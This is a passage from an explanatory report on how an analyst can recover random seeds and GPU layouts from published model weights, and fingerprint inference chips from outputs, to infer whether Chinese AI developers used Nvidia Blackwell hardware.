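When the guess is wrong, the regenerated values are effectively random, so the typical chance correlation is 1/√n even though training makes a model's weights depend on one another. A few very large weights could still dominate the sum and make unusual correlations more common than the bell curve predicts, so a careful analyst would limit their influence.

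The argument depends on Philox producing numbers that behave as if they were random. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties* ran a demanding set of 106 statistical tests on Philox with about 2,000 seeds, and no test failed for more than 2.1 per cent of them. This is reassuring, but the tests examined each seed separately, whereas the search compares many seeds with the same weights. An analyst can check whether the numbers also behave randomly across seeds by plotting the search's scores. Nearly all of its guesses are wrong, so their scores should spread around zero as the formula predicts.

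An analyst with the correct seed is unlikely to confuse the two layouts. Suppose an H100 created an array of 100 million weights, and the published weights have a correlation of 0.01 with the true starting values. Under the formula, the 132-SM layout would score about 100 sigma. The 148-SM layout would score only about 0.3 sigma, because it puts the right numbers in just the first 270,336 places.

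### The search

An analyst normally knows neither the seed nor the layout, and has to search for both. As Owen describes it, Unemployment Labs tried candidate combinations and kept the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested it on weights it had not used in the search. Written out as an algorithm, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Choose an array with more elements than T, and set some of its weights aside.
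2. Propose a seed, a thread count T and a starting place in the streams.
3. For each weight i that remains in the search, calculate the number from thread i mod T at draw floor(i/T), counted from the starting place, and convert it into a starting weight.
4. Correlate these regenerated values with the published weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other candidate, keeping the one with the highest correlation.
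6. Regenerate the weights set aside in step 1, using the winning candidate without any adjustment, and correlate again.

Step 6 is necessary because the best candidate in a very large search will score highly even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose it scores 9 sigma on 810,000 weights, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.01. If the match is real and the other weights have survived equally well, testing the candidate on 81 million of them should give about 90 sigma. A chance match would probably score between −3 and 3 on those weights.

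Searching takes much less computation with Philox than with a sequential generator, because the analyst can calculate any element without producing the ones before it. A quick first test could use only 100 weights from a nearly intact row, where a true match would score about 10 sigma. Unemployment Labs searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. Checking 100 weights for each would mean calculating 600 trillion values. If one GPU could produce and compare 100 billion values a second, a round figure for illustration, this would take 100 minutes.

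The search takes far more computation if no rows are nearly intact. With a correlation of 0.01, the analyst would need 4 million weights for every candidate seed to reach 20 sigma, which would take the same GPU more than seven years, or a thousand GPUs about three days. The most practical approach is therefore to find the seed from the best-preserved weights and then confirm it with the far more numerous ordinary ones.

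Another possible shortcut is to search for the seed alone and compare the layouts afterwards. The first 270,336 elements of the first array a developer fills after setting the seed are the same on all three layouts, so this could work if enough of their starting values survive. But with a correlation of 0.01, those elements would give only about 5 sigma, too little to stand out among billions of candidate seeds.

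### How recoverable is a seed?

The answer depends mostly on how many seeds the developer might have used. PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities, but people tend to choose from a far smaller range. Thomas used 42, and Prabhu and colleagues found machine-learning software that sets seeds from a fixed piece of text or the system clock. An analyst can try likely seeds like these first, then all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds. Six trillion combinations would cover every 32-bit seed with about 1,400 different layouts.

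Security researchers have run similar searches. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) examined InstaHide, which disguises private images by mixing them and applying random masks. InstaHide's code used a random number generator called the Mersenne Twister. The researchers tried all 4.3 billion possible seeds, using a quick test to recognise the right one, and could then undo the masks. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) applied the idea to image generators, which start from random noise. It found that the commonly used 32-bit seeds made a brute-force search much easier, and that a recovered seed helped an attacker work out the user's prompt.

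Both cases show that searching the whole 32-bit range is practical. They were easier than the problem with trained weights in one respect, because the evidence had not been altered by months of training. The researchers who attacked InstaHide also noted that their attack would have failed if the method had published each number without its sign, because the necessary information would have been lost. Training also discards a great deal of information, so the search for a chip works only on models where enough of it remains.

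Another approach would be to exploit a mathematical weakness in Philox itself, which could in principle recover a seed too large to find by trial and error. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks on Philox and a related generator, Threefry, that need few resources. This is not very surprising, as Philox's designers aimed for speed and good statistical behaviour. PyTorch's developers have warned that their default generators are unsuitable for cryptography.

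It may not transfer easily to model weights, however. Codebreakers usually work from a generator's exact output. Software produces a starting weight by converting that output to fit a bell curve and rounding it, often to two bytes, so even a perfectly preserved row contains only part of the original information. Someone would have to demonstrate an attack that tolerates this loss. The search that Unemployment Labs used requires a limited range of seeds and enough surviving weights, but it doesn't depend on a weakness in Philox.

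For the same reason, a stronger generator would not protect a developer that kept using 32-bit seeds. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* makes this point about a PyTorch option that encrypts the generator's output but still starts from a 32-bit seed. A randomly chosen 64-bit seed would be much harder to find. One GPU generating 100 billion values a second would need nearly 600 years to check 100 weights against every 64-bit seed for a single layout, and 10,000 GPUs would need about three weeks. Rejecting bad candidates after a few weights would shorten the search, so a well-funded analyst could conceivably complete it.

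A 256-bit seed would make a brute-force search infeasible. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* recommends one, together with a secure generator called ChaCha20, which made producing random noise about eight times slower. An image generator incurs that delay for every picture, but a developer initialises a model only once, before months of training. Alich and colleagues likewise describe a secure replacement with a negligible effect on the overall work. Developers can therefore hide their chips with little extra computation, and the method will probably be most useful on models initialised before DePue published it in November 2026.

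### What the method needs

Above all, the developer must have created the starting weights on a GPU with PyTorch's standard routine, or with something that arranges numbers in the same way. Other libraries differ. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) notes that the numerical library NumPy has a 64-bit version of Philox where PyTorch uses a 32-bit one, and that TensorFlow offers a choice between Philox and Threefry. Even within PyTorch, a developer that creates the weights on an ordinary processor uses a different generator and leaves no trace of a GPU's SMs. A failed search is therefore weak evidence about which chips the developer has.

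The analyst also has to reconstruct how the developer's software divided the model. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the software may split an array among, say, eight chips and let each fill its own part. The rule then applies separately within each part, possibly with a different seed, and the analyst must find the boundaries. The developer may also have rearranged or joined arrays before publication. Each unknown multiplies the number of candidates, which is presumably why a search over seeds and layouts can involve trillions of candidates even when only a few types of chip are in question.

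Developers also often round the weights before publication to make the files smaller. Rounding rules out an exact match for the affected weights but doesn't necessarily destroy the correlation. If a starting value of 0.0167 becomes 0.02 and another of −0.0312 becomes −0.03, the pattern is still recognisable. Very coarse rounding would weaken the correlation, so the analyst would need more weights to reach the same sigma.

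The trace comes from the chip that initialised the array, and the company that released the model may not have done that step. If a company further trains another developer's open-weight model, the new version will keep much of the original trace. An American model initialised on Blackwell, adapted in China on Huawei chips and published under a new name could still match Blackwell. An analyst therefore has to find out whether the second company built the model from scratch before drawing a conclusion about that company. Parts added later carry their own traces. For example, Unemployment Labs found a small Blackwell component in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which is otherwise built on Hopper-era weights.

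### Chips the method cannot tell apart

A thread count can distinguish two chips only if they have different numbers of SMs. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have 132, so the same seed and software produce the same arrangement on all three, and more weights or a higher sigma would not help tell them apart. The B200 is likewise indistinguishable from the B300, and the GB200 from the GB300. Unemployment Labs lists the H800 beside DeepSeek-V3, but it relies on DeepSeek's own statement for the exact chip.

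This limitation matters mainly for Hopper. An investigator might want to know whether a Chinese developer had used H800s or smuggled H100s, and the layout cannot show which.

Nvidia's gaming chips are easier to rule out. Recent ones allow 1,536 threads per SM instead of 2,048, so no whole number of SMs would match the 303,104 threads of a B200 (it would take 197⅓) or the total for a GB200 (202⅔). But PyTorch reads both the number of SMs and the threads per SM from the chip's software, and doesn't separately check the manufacturer. Any device that reports 148 or 152 units with 2,048 threads each, including a specially configured AMD chip, can therefore produce the Blackwell arrangement.

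## Testing the match and reading the results

DePue's search found Blackwell thread counts in six models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. According to Unemployment Labs, each company had also released an earlier model that matches Hopper.

| Developer | Last model to match Hopper throughout | Models that match Blackwell | SMs | Possible chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
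| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 | B200, B300 |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 | GB200, GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 | GB200, GB300 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 | GB200, GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 | B200, B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 | GB200, GB300 |

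These six models give at most five independent findings because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs thinks Moonshot may have made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further.

Moonshot posted Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. It built most of the model on older weights that match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. If that reading is right, Moonshot was already using some Blackwell hardware before it released K3, and it had access to more than one kind, because K3 matches the GB200 or GB300. DeepSeek's two V4 models differ in the same way. An investigator tracing either company's supply should therefore expect to find at least two types of Blackwell server.

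The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all still match Hopper. This is only weak evidence that these companies are not using Blackwell, because a new model made by further training an older one keeps the older model's trace. Kimi K2.7-Code would have looked like an ordinary Hopper model if Moonshot had not added a new part to it.

The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI. DePue found no Nvidia trace in the published weights. That fits Meituan's account but does not confirm it, because a search can find nothing for other reasons.

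### Could the matches be luck?

A search through about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout will turn up some high scores even if every combination is wrong. Suppose the scores of wrong guesses follow a bell curve around zero. The chance that any one of them exceeds z sigma is then roughly e^(−z²/2), where e is about 2.718. Among N guesses, about N × e^(−z²/2) should exceed z, and the best score will usually be close to the point where that number falls to one:

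N × e^(−z²/2) = 1, so z = √(2 ln N)

For 6 trillion guesses, ln N is about 29.4 and z is about 7.7. Unemployment Labs puts z at about 8. The formula slightly overstates how often high scores occur, and a more exact calculation gives about 7.3, so 8 is somewhat cautious.

The best scores for the six models are between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the lowest score Unemployment Labs gives for any single test is 20 sigma. A search would have to cover about 10⁸⁷ combinations before a 20-sigma score was likely to occur by chance.

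Undercounting the attempts would matter little here, because the expected best score rises so slowly as attempts increase. The real number may exceed 6 trillion, since an analyst could also try different arrays, models and ways of cleaning the data. But even if DePue had tried a million times as many combinations, the expected best score would rise only from 7.7 to 9.3.

The scores of wrong guesses might also spread more widely than the formula assumes, for instance if a few very large weights dominate the sum. But the spread would have to be more than six times as wide for luck to produce 49 sigma, and a spread that wide would be obvious in a plot of the search's scores.

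The differences between the six scores matter less than they may seem to. A perfect match over n weights scores √n, so the score depends heavily on how many starting values have survived. If each row of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's vocabulary table holds 4,096 weights, a perfect match over the 469 rows that DePue selected would score about 1,386, so the top score of 1,385 may well belong to that model. A score of 49 could come from 24 million weights with a correlation of only 0.01. Both scores practically rule out luck, and the higher one does not make Blackwell 28 times as likely.

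Sigma also cannot distinguish between causes that produce the same pattern. If another make of chip put the same numbers in the same places, it would get the same score as a Blackwell chip. Other tests are needed to rule out such a cause or a mistake in the analysis.

### The 24 known answers

Developers have publicly named the hardware for 24 of the models that DePue examined, and the method agreed with them every time. This is a useful check on the whole procedure, including errors that sigma does not measure, but 24 is a small number. If the method gave a wrong answer for a fraction q of models, the chance of 24 correct answers in a row would be:

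(1 − q)²⁴

If the true error rate were 11.7 per cent, the chance of a perfect record over 24 models would be about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect record is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12 per cent. The real rate may be far lower, but these 24 cases alone are not enough to show that.

The calculation also assumes that the 24 cases are independent. They may not be, because a developer often uses the same software for several models or builds one on another. Moonshot, for example, disclosed H800s for both Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, but K2.5 is a further-trained version of K2, so a correct reading of both would show little more than a correct reading of one. The limit rises quickly as the number of independent cases falls:

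| Independent cases, all correct | Highest error rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 95% |

It also matters how many of the 24 models came from Blackwell. Unemployment Labs names one in its main findings, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia's technical report lists the GB200 as the hardware for one phase of the model's training, and the weights match 152 SMs, as expected for that chip.

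If Nemotron-3 Ultra was the only Blackwell model and the other 23 were Hopper, the test would still check for the error that matters most for an accusation, mistaking Hopper for Blackwell. It would limit the rate of such false alarms to about 12 per cent. But a single Blackwell model would show almost nothing about how often the method misses Blackwell, and a method that always answered "Hopper" would have got 23 of the 24 right. The high sigma scores make it very unlikely that DePue's method works like that, but a more balanced set of known models would be more convincing.

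The models whose hardware is publicly known may be unrepresentative in other ways, since they probably come mostly from companies with less to hide. They also include few cases of unusual hardware. Ríos and colleagues found only one notable developer, Zhipu, whose own training documents named Huawei's Ascend chips. The 24 disclosures may therefore provide little evidence of how the method handles less common hardware.

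A match between the reading and the developer's statement is also fairly weak evidence when several chips share a layout. The reading for DeepSeek-V3 would have matched DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s even if the company had used H100s.

The order of the readings is modest further evidence that they are correct. At each of the four companies, the Hopper models came before the Blackwell models, as expected if the companies upgraded their equipment. Random mistakes would often break this order. Counting Kimi K2 and K2.5 as one model, and K3 and K3.1-Pro as another, there are 24 ways to distribute the same numbers of Hopper and Blackwell labels within the four companies, and only one puts Hopper first in all of them. However, this check would not detect a mistake that affected all recent models in the same way, such as one caused by a new version of PyTorch that assigned threads differently.

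A better test would be blind trials of the kind a court would want. The analyst should have to commit to an answer for each model, with "cannot tell" allowed. The trials should cover the usual ways developers split arrays, because analysts have the most room for mistakes there. Small models would be cheap to train in large numbers, but researchers would still need to check that the results hold for models trained as long as DeepSeek's.

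### Reproducing the weights on real chips

For two of the six models, DePue also ran PyTorch on physical chips. Antipov reports that a B300 running the standard software reproduced 461 of the 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, including the 445 rows that match bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 with the recovered seed reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

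These runs test whether the analyst has correctly calculated where each number should go, which the rest of the work assumes. In the search, the analyst calculates those positions from a rule in PyTorch's source code. The results could be consistently wrong if the analyst has misunderstood the rule or if the software behaves differently on a new chip, and running the software on the chip itself avoids that problem. The H100 serves as a control, showing that the match depends on the hardware layout as well as the seed.

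Thirteen rows can provide strong evidence of a match in Kimi K3 because each row holds thousands of weights. If each row held 4,096 weights, thirteen nearly perfect matches would give about 230 sigma. A more important test is whether the seed and layout that fit these rows also fit other parts of the model, which would show that the surviving rows came from the same initialisation as the rest. Otherwise, the pattern could belong to a small part that Moonshot added, as in Kimi K2.7-Code.

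The remaining four models have less direct support. DePue's two physical tests covered both Blackwell layouts, so they show that the rule works for 148 and 152 SMs. They did not check the seed or the division of arrays that DePue recovered for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 or Ling-3.1-flash. Someone with access to a suitable chip could easily run those four next.

### The AMD alternative

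Unemployment Labs has identified one other type of hardware that could leave the same layout, AMD's MI300X, a data-centre chip that competes with Nvidia's. Owen explains that an operator can configure it to use 148 or 152 of its processor units, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same arrangements as the Blackwell chips. A physical match on a Blackwell chip therefore does not rule out an AMD chip.

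To tell the two makers apart, DePue used small differences in how their chips carry out the same calculation. Turning a generator's output into a starting weight requires operations such as logarithms and cosines, which a chip can only approximate. Two chips can therefore differ in the last digit of a result, as two calculators might give 0.016652 and 0.016653. Rounding removes most of these differences, but a few remain in the stored weights.

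DePue looked at 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly. If AMD chips had created the weights, training would have had to change hundreds of values to exactly what an Nvidia chip would have produced. That is not credible, so DePue has ruled out AMD chips for this model.

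The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. It probably needs weights that still match their starting values to the last digit, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has unusually many of them. A row that training has shrunk by a fraction of a per cent can still show the layout clearly, but it no longer shows how the original chip rounded.

Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for the five models because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. AMD is somewhat more plausible for the four models with the 152-SM layout than for MiniMax-M3, which has the 148-SM layout. A full MI300X has 304 units, so an operator could arrive at 152 by dividing each chip evenly in two, but there is no similarly obvious reason to choose 148.

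It still seems unlikely even for those four. Moonshot and Ant Group would both have had to switch from Nvidia to AMD around the time Nvidia's newer chips were spreading, and DeepSeek would have had to create V4-Flash on Nvidia chips and V4-Pro on AMD chips, though it released both in the same month. AMD's chips also need different low-level software, so a company that switches has to adapt and test much of its code.

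An investigator who mistook an MI300X for a GB200 might overlook a lawful sale. AMD's chips need a licence for export to China too, but by AMD's published figures the MI300X has a total processing performance of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes a second. Both are just within the limits for case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, whereas Blackwell chips such as the GB200 are well outside them.

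AMD is the only alternative that Unemployment Labs has identified, but there may be others. Chinese chipmakers are obvious candidates, because they often design their chips to run software written for Nvidia's. To produce the same match, a Chinese chip would need both the right thread count and a version of PyTorch that assigned the numbers in the same way. DePue's rounding test also makes a Chinese chip implausible for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, unless the chip copied Nvidia's approximations to the last digit.

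### Created on Blackwell, or trained on it?

The largest gap in the evidence is that the fingerprint comes from creating the model's starting weights, and other chips could have done the training. Unemployment Labs writes that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Creating the starting weights takes far less computation than training. A GPU that produced 100 billion values a second would need about ten seconds to create a trillion weights, while training a model of that size would occupy thousands of chips for months. In principle, a single server with eight Blackwell chips could leave the same fingerprint as a cluster that filled a building.

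Developers probably create a model's initial weights on the same hardware they use to train it. A training program normally creates the weights when it starts, then immediately begins training them. Large models are also too big for one chip, so the software usually creates each part of the model on the chip that will train it. A developer that created the weights elsewhere would have to save them, move several terabytes of data and load them again, generally for no benefit.

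The 24 known answers are also some evidence for this. Developers who disclose their hardware generally mean the chips that did the training, whereas DePue's method detects the chips that created the weights. The two agreed in all 24 cases, so starting a model on one layout and training it on another cannot be very common. But the same statistical limit applies, so up to 12 per cent of similar models could still have switched layouts. Companies with only a few restricted chips might also behave differently from companies with plenty.

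A developer might prepare a new model on its first Blackwell server, then find that only its Hopper cluster has enough capacity for the full run. Or it might start a model on rented Blackwell chips and move it to its own chips when the lease ends. In both cases the finished weights would match Blackwell, but most of the training would have happened on other chips.

"Trained on Blackwell" is imprecise because training has several phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. In describing Nemotron-3 Ultra, Nvidia links the GB200 to one phase, which shows that a developer can attribute different phases to different hardware. Kimi K3.1-Pro shares its seed with K3, so its Blackwell trace would be present whichever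 chips Moonshot used for any further training.

Earlier allegations are closer to claims about training, but they include no technical evidence that others can check. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing a major model with several thousand Blackwell chips. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek Trained AI Model On Nvidia's Best Chip Despite US Ban*). The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew.

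The fingerprint can be compared with a specific allegation about Moonshot. In July 2026 Tom's Hardware quoted Kratsios, the White House adviser, as writing that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand. The GB300 has 152 SMs, the number DePue reported for Kimi K3 four months later. If the weights had matched 132 or 148 SMs, Kratsios's statement would have looked less likely, though Moonshot could have used several types of chip. The match supports the claim that Moonshot had access to GB300s, but it cannot show whether Moonshot used the ones in Thailand for K3.

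Blackwell chips probably did at least a substantial part of the training for most of these models. This conclusion is much less certain than the conclusion that the starting values have a Blackwell layout, because it depends not only on the weights but also on assumptions about ordinary engineering practice and on sources with their own interests.

### How the press described the finding

Many readers saw the finding stated more strongly than the evidence supports, and some of that wording came from DePue, who announced on X on 12 November "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four developers had "built their newest models on" Blackwell. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), a Polish account, reproduced the post but warned in a section heading that the evidence was only circumstantial. "Conclusive" is a reasonable word for the evidence that the pattern is not due to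 chance, but it is too strong for the evidence that the models were trained on Blackwell chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* attributed the claim to researchers in its headline, but its opening paragraph described strong evidence that the developers had used the chips for training. Barmann's (2026) *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* also mentioned training in its headline but left the caveat to the article, which quoted Unemployment Labs' wording, "supports, without proving".

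Barmann also wrote, incorrectly, that the Chinese companies had begun training on Nvidia's GPUs only within the previous six months. The earlier models match Nvidia chips too, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had disclosed using them. DePue reported a change from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next. The article then linked the finding to suspicions about Megaspeed, suggesting that the company might have obtained Blackwell chips illegally. The weights don't identify a supplier, so the fingerprint cannot strengthen or weaken suspicion of any particular company.

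Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) had a more careful summary, which referred to Blackwell "traces" in six models and mentioned overseas data centres as a possible explanation. Its headline is still ambiguous, because models are software and cannot contain chips. The difference between "trained on" and "initialised on" is easy to lose in a headline, since few readers know what initialisation is. The simpler wording might do little harm when an official is deciding whether to open an inquiry, but it would do much more in a hearing about how many chips a company had used.

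### Replication and replies

DePue published the verification code and samples of the weights, so other researchers can repeat some of the tests. Antipov noted on 16 November that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. Neither a full replication nor a detailed technical rebuttal appears to have come out by 6 December.

Checking a reported match is far easier than finding it. Someone who already knows the seed and layout can skip the search through 6 trillion combinations and regenerate the relevant rows in seconds. Running DePue's code would confirm that the reported numbers are real and that the samples match the files on Hugging Face, but it might not reveal a mistake in the code's logic. A researcher could look for one by writing a new program from PyTorch's documentation, applying it to weights downloaded directly from the developers, and testing it on models that should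 not match.

Such a replication could settle the main technical questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fairly quickly, because so many of its rows match exactly. The other models would take more work, particularly if the evidence comes from faint correlations across many arrays. Replication would also not show whether the type of chip used to initialise a model was also used to train it, since every researcher would be examining the same weights.

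DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Ant Group and Nvidia do not appear to have replied publicly to the finding. The four developers could answer it by naming the chips they used and publishing enough of their initialisation code for others to reproduce the weights. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a company would have good reason to say nothing if it had used restricted chips, or if it had rented them lawfully and did not want to draw attention to its supplier.

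After earlier reports that DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips through a smuggling ring with fake data centres, Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account of how Moonshot had built Kimi K3, according to Stan (2026), *White House*. Neither response addresses DePue's method, which Unemployment Labs had not yet published. A model could also carry the fingerprint without any smuggling, because its developer could have rented the chips in another country.

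The official who spoke to Reuters in February expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators of its American chips before releasing the model. DeepSeek published V4-Flash and V4-Pro two months later with the initialisation pattern still in their weights, so it probably did not know about this indicator. Developers who know of the method can stop leaving the trace, so its absence from newer models will be weaker evidence of which chips they used.

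## Identifying a chip from a model's answers

A developer can stop leaving a trace in its model's weights, but it still needs a chip to answer the public's questions. Chips and their software round numbers in slightly different ways, which occasionally changes an answer. An outsider can match the pattern of these changes, called an output fingerprint, to a particular combination of chip and software. Researchers have done this very accurately under controlled conditions. However, the fingerprint comes from the chip serving the model, which may be a different type from the one that trained it.

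### Why chips give different answers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every calculation. This means that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the answer. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

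A language model's answer depends on a huge number of sums like this. A GPU saves time by splitting each sum into parts and adding them in parallel. How it does this depends partly on its circuits. *Hawkeye* (2026) examined Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply large tables of numbers. On Hopper chips, they add 16 products to a running total in one stage. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, they do this in two stages and keep one bit fewer of the intermediate result. Software then combines these small sums into larger ones, in a way that can change with the version of a library or the number of requests the chip is handling.

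In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) give an example with two 100 by 100 tables of numbers. Every entry is 0.02 in one table and 0.005 in the other. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the 10,000 products should give exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 (an Ampere chip) gives about 0.99999994, and an H100 gives about 0.99999905.

Differences this small rarely affect what a user reads. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A small change in the scores can change which token comes out on top only if the leading tokens are almost tied. Wimbauer and colleagues asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, which it did not. A system with an A100 gave "No" a probability of 62 per cent, while a system with an H100 gave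 "Yes" a probability of 56 per cent. The two systems also ran different software, so the chip may account for only part of the gap.

### Which settings leave a trace

Rounding differences can identify a chip only if they are repeatable. Naci Cankaya, who studies how to verify claims about AI hardware, tested this in dozens of setups for *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* (December 2025). In nearly every case, repeating a calculation with the same settings gave bit-for-bit identical numbers.

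Cankaya then looked at which settings changed the numbers. Several concern how a service divides its work. The service first processes the user's prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time, and it usually handles several requests together in a batch. If a model is too big for one chip, the operator can split every layer across several chips or give each chip different layers.

| Setting changed | Visible when the tester uses the same type of chip | Visible when the tester uses another type |
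|---|---|---|
| Software for the attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
| Method of storing the weights with fewer bits | Yes | Yes |
| Batch size while writing the answer | Yes | No |
| Number of chips sharing each layer | Yes | No |
| Batch size while processing the prompt | No | No |
| Number of chips, if each has different layers | No | No |
| Running several streams of work at once on a chip | No | No |

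A new version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, also left a trace if it changed the code for the main calculations. The batch size while writing the answer and the number of chips sharing each layer can't be detected on another type of chip, because the difference between the chips hides their effects. The choice of chip therefore changes the numbers more than those settings do, which is encouraging for anyone trying to identify a chip.

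A follow-up, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), found that the chip had a smaller effect than the number format or the attention software. An investigator who guesses either of the latter wrong could therefore mistake a software difference for a hardware one. The follow-up also qualified one of the December results. Batch size made no difference when the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, but it could for shorter ones.

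Cankaya found one real source of randomness. Some programs for compressed models let parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the rounding varies from run to run. Of the models tested, only Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking behaved this way. All other results were reproducible, and two versions of the A100 rented from different cloud companies gave identical numbers.

The follow-up also showed that an ordinary processor can reproduce a GPU's rounding. Cankaya's program imitated the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. In a test of the attention calculation on a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An investigator might be able to prepare reference results without having every chip. But using the program requires knowing the software and batch size, which a service does not normally reveal to its users, so it is better suited to an auditor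 with access to the operator's machines and records.

### Tests that use a model's probabilities

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, which Zhang, Foerster and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is the best-known attempt to identify chips from outside. It describes two methods. One searches for border inputs, which are so close to the line between two answers that the model's answer depends on the chip. For example, an image classifier might label the same picture a cat on one chip and a dog on another. This method worked for image models but was too unstable for language models.

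The other method analyses the logits. The researchers asked a language model for random words, because many words are then almost equally likely, and recorded the 256 highest logits for each token. They split each number into its sign, exponent and fraction, then trained a classifier to recognise the patterns typical of each system.

In the white-box tests, the tester knew which model the service was running and could run the same model on chips of known types. The results for language models were very good:

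| Systems to tell apart | Categories | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A6000 chips with the same software | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| A100, A6000 and L40S chips, each with two number formats and three attention programs | 18 | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| L40 and A40 chips in a realistic serving system, each with eight combinations of settings | 16 | 6.3% | 99.1% |
| H100, L40 and A40 chips and AMD's MI300X, each with two number formats | 8 | 12.5% | 97.3% |

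The 83.9 per cent is an average of two very different results. The classifier was right every time with a 16-bit number format called BF16, but with FP16, another 16-bit format, its accuracy for each category was between 64 and 74 per cent. Some of those errors may not matter to an investigator, who needs to identify the chip but not the attention program. When Zhang and colleagues merged the 16 categories of the L40 and A40 test into two, one for each chip, the classifier was 98.5 per cent accurate.

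The black-box tests are much weaker evidence. The tester could see a service's output probabilities but could not train the classifier on the same model, so the researchers trained it on some models and tested it on others. They report results up to three times better than chance, but for identifying number formats, such as FP16 or a compressed 4-bit format, rather than chips. For language models, accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 per cent, where guessing among the four formats would give 25 per cent. The method has not been shown to identify the chips behind an unknown model.

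This makes the method unsuitable for most closed models, whose weights the tester cannot run. Many services also do not return the probabilities the method needs.

### Tests that use only text

In May 2026, Wimbauer and colleagues introduced a method that uses only prompts and the text of the answers, with no need for probabilities. In principle, anyone who can chat with a service could try it. They built 30 systems from four inference engines (the software that receives requests and runs the model), six attention programs and three Nvidia chips: the H100, the A100 and the L4, a smaller chip from the Ada Lovelace generation. They ran three small language models on each system.

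The researchers wrote four kinds of prompt to make rounding differences visible. The first asked the model to recall a rare string of characters from the middle of an unrelated text, and the second asked for a number hidden in a very long text. The third consisted of yes-or-no questions, and the fourth told the model to repeat a sentence 100 times so that the researchers could count the repetitions. They then trained a classifier to match each set of answers to the system that produced it.

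Accuracy depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Chat services often use a higher temperature to make answers more varied. The averages over the three models were:

| Part of the system | Chance | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
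| Attention program | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| Type of chip | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The perfect score at temperature 0 took as few as 113 prompts, which would cost very little to send. The score is less impressive than it looks because answers at temperature 0 are completely repeatable, and the researchers had already recorded the answers of all 30 systems. The classifier only had to match each system's answers to an identical set on record.

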